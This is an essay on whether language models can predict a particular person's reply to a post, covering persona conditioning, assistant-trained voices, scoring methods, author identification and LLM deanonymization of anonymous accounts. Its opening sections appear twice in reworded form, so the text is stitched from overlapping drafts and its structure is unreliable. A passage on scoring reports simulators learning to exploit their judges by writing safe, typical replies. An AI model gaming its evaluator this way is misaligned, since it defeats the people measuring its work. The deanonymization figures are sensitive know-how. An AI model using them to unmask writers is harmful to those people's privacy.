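# Can language models simulate a particular person well enough to predict their reaction to a post?

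## What simulating a particular person involves

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers and companies also use the models to predict how people will answer a survey, react to a news story or reply to a message. Some of this work tries to predict the responses of one particular person rather than people in general.

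An author who has drafted a blog post might want to know what a certain regular commenter will say about it. If she has left a couple of hundred comments on earlier posts, the author can paste some of them into a chatbot along with the draft and ask for the comment she would leave. The chatbot will easily produce a paragraph that sounds a good deal like her. Finding out whether it resembles what she would really have written is much harder, in large part because the author has to decide what would count as success.

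### Three predictions

The author could be asking what the commenter (the *target person*) would say if she replied, whether she would reply at all, or how the readership as a whole would react to the post. Evidence about one of these questions is often weak evidence about the others.

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, are explicit that they study only what a person would say. They collected real replies from X and from a Luxembourgish news site and asked whether models could predict them. Posts that someone read and ignored do not occur in such a dataset, so nothing in it bears on silence. For a possible comment *r*, the full prediction has two factors:

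P(she posts *r*) = P(she replies | post, person) × p(*r* | post, person, she replies)

A chatbot told to write a comment predicts only what a person would say if they commented, not whether they would comment. If a person comments on one post in five, a chatbot that always writes a comment will be wrong about the other four, even if it predicts exactly what they say on the fifth.

An author may want to know how a draft will be received overall, not how any single reader will react. The essayist Gwern Branwen has proposed running drafts past simulated commenters for roughly this purpose. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an overall forecast. If the model makes forty readers too harsh and forty too kind, its forecast of the overall mood can still be accurate. If it makes all eighty too kind, the forecast will be too favorable, and adding more simulated readers will not help. A forecast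 that a third of the audience will object may also be right even if it does not identify which readers will.

### How a model produces a reply

Models work in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give the standard description. The model is a conditional probability distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) over the next token. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A finished reply is therefore a sample from

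p(reply | post, information about the person)

and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A second draw from the same prompt may give a different reply, possibly with a different opinion in it.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write human dialogue as a mixture over hidden speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

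Here *u* is the utterance, *c* is the context and *z* is the speaker's state, meaning their beliefs, mood and aims. The context makes some speakers more likely than others, and each of them might say various things. As an invented example, suppose the regular's past comments leave a 70% chance that she is a sceptic about the post's subject and a 30% chance that she is a sympathiser. Sceptics attack a post like this 90% of the time and sympathisers 20% of the time. The chance of a hostile comment is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, an author who samples only one comment has about a 30% chance of seeing a friendly one and drawing the wrong conclusion.

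Information about the target person helps by narrowing p(z | c), but a short description narrows it very little. Kang and colleagues point out that a handful of traits fits an enormous number of people, so two runs from the same description can produce people with incompatible further traits. They do not count this as a model error, since the experimenter has sampled two different people who both fit the description. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the same point with twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and asks for the answer, then regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never picked one at the start. In the same way, anything the prompt leaves open about a simulated commenter can change from one run to the next.

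### Where the information about a person comes from

Training data can supply the information needed to simulate a well-known writer. A model trained on thousands of columns by a famous columnist, and thousands of pages about him, may need only his name. This doesn't work for an ordinary commenter, and even famous writers are hard to use in tests because the training data may already include the reply the model is supposed to predict. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of this problem with *digital twins*, which are simulations of single real people. The twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with a pre-selected option) in a classic published experiment and none in a newly designed one. A fair test needs a *held-out response*, a real answer that the experimenters keep back for scoring, preferably one that could not have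 been in the model's training data.

For everyone else, the model usually gets its information from text in the prompt. Giving a model information about the target person before it predicts is called *conditioning*. *History conditioning* uses the person's own past posts and replies, and *profile conditioning* uses a description, such as a biography or a list of traits. Schwager and colleagues compared the two by giving models up to 29 earlier exchanges, a profile that a larger model had written from the same material, both, or neither. The amount of text varies a lot between studies. Peng and colleagues put about 128,000 characters of each person's survey answers into the prompt, and found that a summary a tenth as long did about as well.

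The quality of the information probably matters more than the amount. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, put participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results before transcripts of psychology experiments. The effect on predicting individual responses was close to zero, between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations depending on the model. This is discouraging for profile conditioning, but less so for the author with the draft. Many of these experiments involve tasks like pressing one key for real words and another for invented ones, and there is no strong reason why someone's nationality should predict that. Her two hundred comments on similar posts are much closer to what the author wants to know.

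The remaining method is *fine-tuning*, which here means further training on records of human behaviour that changes the model's weights. Schwager and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,800 users per language and tested on 650 others. This taught the models how people on that platform reply, but the models still got everything specific to a test person from the prompt. An author could in principle fine-tune on the one regular's two hundred comments, but that is a very small training set.

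### Why predicting text might reward modelling its author

Language models aren't trained specifically to understand commenters, but the theoretical case for expecting some ability to do so goes back to *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). Text on the internet comes from people with particular beliefs and aims. A single document is mostly consistent, even though the collection as a whole is full of contradictions. A model that has processed the first half of a document can therefore predict the second half better if it has, in some form, an estimate of who is writing. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins by citing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some estimate of what else a person with that belief would think, even though the training data probably contains few such people.

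Andreas tested the idea on a small artificial encyclopedia with three types of author: some believe a set of statements A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements by a single author. He generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels for authorship. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-author, 33% with a B-author, and the remaining 36% only with an author who believed everything, which is close to the true mix of equal thirds. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's initial state to the average for A-articles, it produced A-statements 89% of the time, which shows that the network's internal estimate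 of the author affected its output.

A 2017 experiment on real text, which Andreas recounts, offers some support. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, matching positive and negative ratings with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit's value high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

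Shanahan and colleagues describe the result as role play. They treat the model as a simulator, an idea they take from the pseudonymous writer janus, and call the characters it generates *simulacra*. The simulator has no opinions of its own. It maintains a distribution of characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows it as the text goes on, more like an improvising performer than an actor who has studied a part. On this view the author's request is natural, because the regular commenter is one more character and her past comments are the text that narrows the distribution.

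The toy encyclopedia had only three types of author, and the Amazon unit tracked only one attitude. Andreas claims only that models "sometimes" infer "approximate, partial" representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions. That falls well short of full *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, aims and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Training also rewards a better estimate of the author only where it improves prediction of the next word, and most words in a comment probably depend far more on grammar and topic than on who is writing. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect models to infer what kind of person is writing, but whether they also infer the traits of the particular individual has to be tested.

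### What never reaches the page

The most obvious objection is that much of what drives a reply never appears in text. A person may have slept badly, quarrelled with somebody about the same subject that morning, or read the post on her phone with a minute to spare. Schwager and colleagues cite such unobserved influences as one reason scores on their task are low in absolute terms. In their English data, one real reply to NASA's announcement of the hottest month on record is just "LOL". It is hard to see how the person's history could let a model confidently predict that rather than a sarcastic sentence or no reply.

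Andreas raised a related worry that a person's complete state does not fit in a model's context window, which held a few thousand tokens in 2022. Context windows are now much longer, as the prompts of Peng and colleagues show, but the extra room can only hold more of what somebody wrote down.

Actions are a particular difficulty for simulation. Kang and colleagues observe that people often write about what they have done and what they intend to do, and that intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. They suggest asking a simulated person what she *just did* instead of what she *will do*, because accounts of past actions are more reliable. The suggestion is clever, but they support it with an argument rather than an experiment. It also helps less with predicting silence than with predicting other behaviour, because people rarely mention the posts they did not answer.

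Models also have the opposite problem of containing facts that the target person would not know. Kang and colleagues find that making a model "unknow" such facts is one of the hardest parts of simulation. If the regular always misreads statistics in the same way, a simulation of her may interpret them correctly.

### The assistant's voice

The simulator picture describes a *base model*, one trained only to predict text, but almost nobody uses those. Commercial chatbots are trained further, and Shanahan and colleagues note that this training is meant to give them a friendly, helpful and polite persona. *janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relays a description of ChatGPT as a model simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. If so, the author who asks a chatbot to be the bad-tempered regular is asking one character to imitate another.

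Kang and colleagues used five collections of dialogue to compare open models before and after assistant training. In one dialogue, the user had a private list of preferences for a day out, and the other party opened by asking how they were. The human and the base model both replied that they were fine. The assistant-trained model said it was good and immediately asked for somewhere COVID-friendly with outdoor seating. Across model families, the assistant-trained versions stated three to seven times as many preferences per utterance as humans or base models did. Their replies to the same context also varied less.

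Binz and colleagues found the same tendency outside conversation, in behavioural experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, holds about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Assistant training made models worse at predicting those responses in nearly every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for ordinary instruction training. Within the Qwen family, however, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models, meanwhile, kept getting better at predicting the responses.

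*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compared ways to make models' replies more like human ones. Prompts, including a persona prompt describing an ordinary Reddit or StackExchange respondent, had small or inconsistent effects. Fine-tuning on real human responses brought the length and variety of replies closer to human values in all four evaluations, and made the replies harder to tell from human ones.

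I would not conclude from this that the author should go and find a base model.

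## What simulating a particular person involves

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers and companies also use them to predict how people will answer a survey, react to a news story or reply to a message. Some of this work is about predicting one particular person rather than people in general.

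Suppose an author has drafted a blog post and wants to know what a regular commenter will say about it. The commenter has left a couple of hundred comments on earlier posts. The author pastes some of them into a chatbot along with the draft, asks for the comment this reader would leave, and gets back a paragraph that sounds much like her. Getting this paragraph is easy, but it is much harder to find out whether it resembles what she would really have written, in large part because it is hard to decide what would count as success.

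### Three predictions

The author could be asking what the commenter (the *target person*) would say if she replied, whether she would reply at all, or how readers as a whole would react to the post. Evidence about one of these questions is often weak evidence about the others.

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, are explicit that they study only what a person would say. They took real replies from X and from a Luxembourgish news site and asked whether models could predict them. Posts that someone read and ignored do not occur in such a dataset, so nothing in it bears on silence. For a possible comment *r*, the full prediction has two factors:

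P(she posts *r*) = P(she replies | post, person) × p(*r* | post, person, she replies)

A chatbot told to write a comment supplies only the right-hand factor. If the regular leaves a comment on one post in five, a tool that always writes one is wrong about her four times out of five, even if it predicts her wording perfectly when she does comment.

An author who worries about how a draft will be received may care only about the overall reaction, and the essayist Gwern Branwen has proposed running drafts past simulated commenters for roughly this purpose. Errors about individual readers can cancel out in such a forecast. If the model makes forty readers too harsh and forty too kind, its forecast of the overall mood can still be accurate. But if it makes all eighty too kind, the forecast will be too favorable, and adding more simulated readers will not help. A forecast that a third of the audience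 will object may also be right even if it does not identify which readers those are.

### How a model produces a reply

Models work in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give the standard description. The model is a conditional probability distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) over the next token. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A finished reply is therefore a sample from

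p(reply | post, information about the person)

and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A second draw from the same prompt may give a different reply, possibly with a different opinion in it.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write human dialogue as a mixture over hidden speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

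Here *u* is the utterance, *c* is the context and *z* is the speaker's state, meaning their beliefs, mood and aims. The context makes some states more likely than others, and a speaker in any one state might say various things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regular's past comments leave a 70% chance that she is a sceptic about the post's subject and a 30% chance that she is a sympathiser. Sceptics attack a post like this nine times in ten and sympathisers twice in ten. The chance of a hostile comment is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. An author who samples one comment from the model has a 31% chance of seeing a friendly one and wrongly concluding that she will probably approve, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

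Information about the target person narrows p(z | c), but a short description narrows it very little. Kang and colleagues note that a handful of traits fits an enormous number of people, so two runs from the same description can produce people with incompatible further traits. They don't count this as a model error, because the experimenter has sampled two different people who both fit the description. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up, asks for the answer, and then regenerates that answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies, because it never chose one. Likewise, a simulated commenter has no fixed traits or opinions beyond what the prompt settles, so these can differ between runs.

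### Where the information about a person comes from

A model trained on thousands of columns by a famous columnist, and thousands of pages about him, may need only his name to simulate him. This doesn't work for an ordinary commenter. It also makes testing difficult even for famous people, because the reply the model is asked to predict may already be in its training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) encountered a version of this problem in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which tested *digital twins*, simulations of single real people. Their twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with a pre-selected option) in a classic published experiment and none in a new one. A fair test needs a *held-out response*, a real answer that the experimenters keep back for scoring, preferably one too recent to be in the training data.

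For everyone else, the information usually comes from text in the prompt. *Conditioning* means giving a model information about the target person before it predicts. *History conditioning* uses the person's own past posts and replies, and *profile conditioning* uses a description, such as a biography or a list of traits. Schwager and colleagues compared the two by giving models up to 29 earlier exchanges, a profile that a larger model had written from the same material, both, or, as a control, neither. The amount of text varies a lot between studies. Peng and colleagues put about 128,000 characters of survey answers into each twin's prompt, and found that a summary a tenth as long did about as well.

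The kind of information probably matters more than the amount. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, added participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results to the start of transcripts of psychology experiments. This barely changed how well the models predicted individual responses (by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, depending on the model). The result is discouraging for conditioning a model on a profile, but less so for the author with the draft. Some of these experiments involve tasks such as pressing one key for real words and another for invented ones, and there is no strong reason why someone's nationality should predict their responses. Two hundred comments on similar posts are much closer to what the author wants to know.

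The remaining route is *fine-tuning*, further training that changes the model's weights, here on records of human behaviour. Schwager and colleagues fine-tuned models on 3,800 users per language and tested them on 650 others. The training therefore taught the models how people on that platform reply, while everything specific to a test user still came from the prompt. An author could in principle fine-tune a model on the regular's comments, but two hundred comments are a very small training set.

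### Why predicting text might reward modelling its author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a reason to expect language models to have some understanding of commenters, even though their basic training isn't designed to teach it. Text on the internet comes from people with particular beliefs and aims, and each document is mostly consistent even though the collection as a whole is full of contradictions. So a model that has processed the first half of a document can predict the second half better if it has, in some form, an estimate of who is writing. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins by citing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some estimate of what else a person who believes this would believe, even though its training data probably contains little writing by such people.

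Andreas tested the idea on a small artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believe a set of statements A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels for authorship. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-author, 33% with a B-author, and the remaining 36% only with an author who believed everything, which is close to the true mix of equal thirds. A simple linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's initial state to the average for A-articles, it produced A-statements 89% of the time, so the network's internal estimate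 of the author type also affected its output.

An experiment on real text offers some support. Andreas recounts that in 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

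Shanahan and colleagues describe this sort of behaviour as role play. They treat the model as a simulator, an idea they take from the pseudonymous writer janus, and call the characters it generates *simulacra*. The simulator itself has no opinions. It maintains a distribution of characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows it as the text goes on, more like an improvising performer than an actor who has studied a part. On this view, the author's request is a natural one, because the regular commenter is one more character and her past comments are the text used to narrow the distribution.

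The toy encyclopedia had only three types of author, and the Amazon unit tracked only one attitude. Andreas claims only that models "sometimes" infer "approximate, partial" representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions. This falls well short of full *theory of mind* (the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, aims and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them). Training also rewards a better estimate of the author only where it improves prediction of the next word, and most words in a comment probably depend far more on grammar and topic than on who is writing. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect models to infer what kind of person is writing, but whether they can also distinguish the individual has to be tested.

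### What never reaches the page

The most obvious objection is that much of what drives a reply never appears in text. The regular may have slept badly, argued with somebody about the same subject that morning, or read the post on her phone in a hurry. Schwager and colleagues cite unobserved influences as one reason scores on their task are low in absolute terms. In their English data, one real reply to NASA's announcement of the hottest month on record is just "LOL". It is hard to see what history would let a model confidently predict that reply rather than a sarcastic sentence or no reply.

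Andreas also raised the concern that a person's complete state does not fit in a model's context window, which in 2022 held a few thousand tokens. Context windows are now much longer, as the prompts of Peng and colleagues show, but the added space can only hold more of what somebody wrote down.

Actions are particularly hard to simulate. Kang and colleagues observe that people write a lot about what they have done and what they intend to do, but that intentions predict behaviour poorly. They suggest asking a simulated person what she *just did* instead of what she *will do*, because accounts of past actions are more reliable. They offer this as an argument, not an experimental result. It would also help less with predicting silence than with predicting other behaviour, since people rarely report the posts they did not answer.

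Models also have the opposite problem of containing too much knowledge. Kang and colleagues say one of the hardest parts of simulation is making a model "unknow" facts that the target person wouldn't know. Even if the regular always misreads statistics in the same way, a simulation of her may read them correctly.

### The assistant's voice

The simulator picture describes a *base model*, one trained only to predict text. Companies train commercial chatbots further to try to give them a friendly, helpful and polite persona, as Shanahan and colleagues note. *janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, repeats a description of ChatGPT as a model simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. If this is right, the author who asks a chatbot to play the bad-tempered regular is asking one character to imitate another.

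Kang and colleagues used five collections of dialogue to compare open models before and after assistant training. In one case, the user being simulated had a private list of preferences for a trip, and the other party opened by asking how they were. The human and the base model both said they were fine, thanks. The assistant-trained model said it was good and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, the assistant-trained versions stated an average of roughly three to seven preferences per utterance, compared with about one for humans and base models. Part of that gap comes from how preferences were counted, since assistant-trained models repeat the wording of the list and base models paraphrase it. But the assistant-trained models' replies to the same context also varied less.

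Binz and colleagues found a similar tendency outside conversation, in behavioural experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, holds about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Assistant training made models worse at predicting those responses in nearly every comparison. The average effect was small, 0.11 standard deviations for ordinary instruction training, but within the Qwen family it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Meanwhile, base models kept getting better at predicting the responses.

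*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compared several ways to make models' replies more like people's, including a persona prompt describing an ordinary Reddit or StackExchange respondent. Fine-tuning on real human responses brought the length and variety of replies closer to those of human replies in all four evaluations. Prompting had smaller or less consistent effects.

The author would not necessarily get better predictions from a base model. Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur, an open model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human behaviour in experiments, and these did worse than twins built on the ordinary commercial GPT-4.1. They suspect that Centaur's weaker underlying model is one of the reasons. The before-and-after comparisons cover only open models, so they don't show how much the largest commercial models lose. A simulation with a flattened voice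 could also still estimate what someone thinks fairly well. For example, it could get the regular's objection right but phrase it far too nicely.

### Scoring answers

When the reply is a choice among fixed options, the simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of predictions that match the real answer. An accuracy figure means little without a baseline and a ceiling to compare it with. Suppose 60% of people give the same answer to a question. Always guessing that answer scores 60% with no information about any individual, and this is the *population baseline*. Suppose also that people asked again some weeks later repeat their own answer 80% of the time. This is the *retest ceiling*, the practical upper limit for a simulation. A simulation that scores 66% is then 6 points above the baseline and 14 points below the ceiling.

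| | Accuracy | Share of the ceiling | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 60% | 60/80 = 75% | 0% |
| The twin | 66% | 66/80 = 82.5% | (66 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 30% |
| People repeating themselves | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The twin is 82.5% as accurate as the person herself, but the baseline already reaches 75%, so the twin has captured only 30% of what personal information could add. Published results often use the first measure, which is more flattering. Peng and colleagues report that twins built from two-hour interviews reached 85% of retest accuracy in one earlier study, and that twins built from a survey dataset called Twin-2K-500 reached 88% in another. They add that the Twin-2K-500 study did not compare its twins with simpler ones built from demographics alone.

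A very good simulation's accuracy could in principle exceed the retest figure. Someone who says yes nine times in ten, at random, gives the same answer twice only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a forecaster who always predicts yes for her is right 90% of the time.

For answers on a scale, Peng and colleagues give partial credit, calculated as one minus the distance between the twin's answer and the human's as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that says 6 where the human said 5 scores 0.833. The baseline matters even more here because random answers also earn partial credit. Across their 19 studies, random answers scored 0.629, the model with no personal information 0.734, a twin with 14 demographic facts 0.746, and a twin with over 500 of the person's own answers 0.748.

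*Individual-level correlation* measures whether predicted differences between people match the real ones. Suppose two readers rate their agreement with a post at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation that predicts 3 for both and one that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per reader, but only the second puts the readers in the right order. In one of Peng and colleagues' outcomes, a rating of how far people felt a lack of control, adding the full survey answers to the demographic facts raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. This contrast was unusually sharp. Across all outcomes, the full twins averaged a correlation of 0.20, against 0.15 for demographics alone, and no other setting or model the team tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, exceeded 0.23.

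Reported correlations can be calculated across people or across questions, and the two measure different things. Peng and colleagues calculate a correlation across people for each question. The interview study calculated one across questions for each person, and found much higher values. Nearly everybody gives high answers to some questions, so a simulation can do well on the interview study's measure without distinguishing one person from another.

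### Scoring written replies

Comments are free text, and nobody has a fully satisfactory way of scoring predictions of them. Since a model outputs probabilities, one option is to measure how probable it made the real reply, without generating one. Binz and colleagues use this measure, the *negative log-likelihood* (−log p of the real response, so lower is better). It rewards a model for being uncertain when the response is hard to predict, but it is also sensitive to wording. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *HUMANLM* that the same person might write "not a good start" or "bad idea" to express the same disagreement, and that people may not reproduce their own replies exactly.

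*Word overlap* is a cruder measure with the same weakness. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the generated and real replies share, and BLEU counts shared sequences of words. Schwager and colleagues' best unmodified model for English, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.053 on BLEU, where 1 would be an exact match. Overlap is good at detecting pet phrases and hashtags, but it is a poor measure of whether two comments agree.

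*Embedding distance* is meant to measure how much two replies differ in meaning. A separate model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and the score is the distance between the two lists. In one example from Schwager and colleagues, a post complained about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user replied "Story of my life", while a fine-tuned model told the poster to be grateful for having a job, and the distance was suitably large at 0.58. But a simulated condolence that said much the same as the real one scored 0.29, while a burst of abuse in place of a mild remark about Skittles scored 0.27. Differences in the middle of the range are therefore not much help in judging a single reply.

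The last method is the *model judge*, a second language model that compares the prediction with the real response. The judge used by Wu and colleagues extracts the attitudes in each reply and scores how well they match. It also scores particular aspects such as belief, emotion and stance. Imitation's most damaging errors are in stance. Models that had only learned to copy users' replies got the tone right but often expressed the opposite opinion. When the researchers used a different judge on political comments, the ranking of the simulators stayed the same. The absolute scores are harder to interpret. The judge gave their best system 25.6 out of 100 on replies to Reddit posts about personal problems. But when 111 people answered posts from the same collection and compared the system's replies with their own, they rated the similarity 6.5 out of 10 on average.

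Simulators can also learn to exploit the judges that score them. Kang and colleagues cite work in which training a simulator to score well with a judge lowered the probability it gave to real human replies. They attribute part of the problem to judges that rate how human each reply seems in isolation, and so can't detect a lack of diversity. Such a judge scores the most typical comment highest, so a simulator that writes the same safe comment every time can outscore a real person, who sometimes writes something odd. They propose comparing whole sets of real and simulated replies, which makes the repetition obvious.

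## What models infer about a writer from text

The author with the draft is relying on the chatbot to infer something about the regular commenter from her old comments. Researchers can test this step separately from prediction by giving a model some writing and asking for a fact about the writer that they can check, such as her name, occupation or score on a personality test. Models do much better on some of these tasks than on others. They are best at naming the writer, which is probably the least useful task to the author.

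### Naming the author

Enthusiasts call a model's ability to recognise a writer from a passage *truesight*. The essay *Truesight* also uses the word for inferring what kind of person is writing, such as a non-native English speaker who works in finance and is typing on a phone. It explains this ability much as Andreas does, saying that training to predict the next word rewards a model for estimating who is writing.

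Much of the early evidence was anecdotal. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her in April 2026 from 125 words of an unpublished column. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Claude also identified her from a school progress report and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. A friend got the same result for the column on his own computer, so Claude probably wasn't reading her account details.

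For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues ran a controlled test in November 2026. They gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web search, writing samples or list of candidates. Their most convincing dataset is 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, whereas picking one of the reviewers at random would be right about 0.03% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%.

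ICML reviewers are in some respects easy to identify, because most of them presumably publish under their own names and a review reveals which subfield its writer knows well. Reddit comments are closer to the author's situation. Fable 5.2 gave the correct username for 31% of comments posted after the models' training data ended, and Opus 5.5 did so for 17%. Fable's score was 69% for accounts with more than 500 posts in the past year, and it ranged from 79% in a forum about C++ to 13% in one about anthropology. The result looks weaker when counting people instead of comments, since Fable named only 26% of the 860 users even once.

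Users can often tell from Fable's stated confidence when it has recognised a writer. On the public texts, Fable gave at least 25% confidence for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

### Familiar writers and strangers

Recognition depends heavily on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to rate its familiarity with fiction writers from their names alone. It then identified 92% of the stories by writers it rated very familiar, 20% of those by writers it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 stories by writers it rated unfamiliar. On Reddit, it never identified an account that had no earlier activity in the same forum.

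Piper found the same limit when she tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names. Claude failed to name them, but in one case, where the passage came from a private chat group, it guessed two other members of the group, both close friends of the writer. She suspects that people pick up writing habits from their social circle. If so, the model had placed the writer in roughly the right group and then named the members who appeared in its training data.

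Models can sometimes identify people with a modest public presence from their writing. Järviniemi, in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, reports that Claude named him about half the time from a few short messages and easily picked him from a list of about twenty Finns. The messages were about an experiment on whether language models can identify him, which helped somewhat because few people write about that.

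More reasoning also helps in these intermediate cases. Raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its accuracy from 8% to 38% for Reddit users it rated a little familiar, but only from 88% to 89% for those it rated very familiar. Desai and colleagues compare this to the way extra reasoning helps models recall rare facts.

A model may also fail to name a writer because it declines to, rather than because it lacks the ability. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a post by a self-described minor internet presence, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused requests to name a writer far more often than Opus 4.7 did, and never identified the post's writer when it did guess. Some commenters thought Anthropic had trained the model to hold back, while others thought its ability had declined. The model identified one better-known commenter in one test but failed in another. These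 informal tests can't settle which explanation is right.

Recognising a writer and learning about one from a sample are different abilities. If the regular posts prolifically elsewhere, the model may connect her comments with hundreds of others in its training data, giving it more information than the prompt contains. If the model doesn't recognise her, it has only her two hundred comments. Success with famous columnists is very weak evidence of how well the model will use those comments.

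### Linking two accounts

Matching tests are more informative about strangers, because the researchers supply all the texts being compared. Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) distinguish one-to-one tests, in which the model judges whether two texts have the same author, from one-to-many tests, in which it picks the author of a text from several candidates. One-to-many tests get harder as the number of candidates grows.

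Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran one-to-many tests on pools of thousands of people. Their system can decline to guess, so they measure both *precision*, the share of its guesses that are right, and *recall*, the share of people with a match in the pool whom it correctly matches. The table gives the system's recall when tuned to 99% precision, alongside that of an older statistical method that doesn't use a language model to do the matching.

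| What the system had to match | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A LinkedIn profile with a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| One Reddit user's film comments in two sets of forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| One Reddit user's comments before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

GPT-5.2 made the final check in the LinkedIn and film tests, and Gemini 3 Pro chose the match in the other test. Performance fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000.

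The LinkedIn figures probably overstate how many people the system would find in practice. Lermen and colleagues could only check matches for Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and then had a model strip out the names and links. People who do that may not be trying very hard to stay anonymous. The table also assumes that everyone has a match somewhere in the pool. When only a fraction π of people do, precision becomes

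precision(π) = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here *T* is the share of people with a match whom the system matches correctly, *M* is the share of them it matches to the wrong person, and *F* is the share of people with no match for whom it names somebody anyway. With invented values of T = 0.5, M = 0.02 and F = 0.01, precision is 96% if everybody has a match. If only one person in a hundred has a match, precision drops to 33%, because most of the system's guesses are then about people with no match.

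A system can limit wrong matches by guessing only when it is very sure. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could identify 9% of the people who had one, with 90% of its guesses correct. I would treat that estimate cautiously.

 It requires *F* to be below about one in a million, and the researchers measured *F* on only 5,000 people without a match.

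The system relied mainly on what people said, such as where they had worked or studied, and less on how they said it. In the film test, the profiles held only film titles, estimated ratings and remarks about the films. Recall at 90% precision was 3% for users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of forums and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A model can probably learn more from the regular's comments if she has written a lot about the subjects of interest.

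### Age, place and occupation

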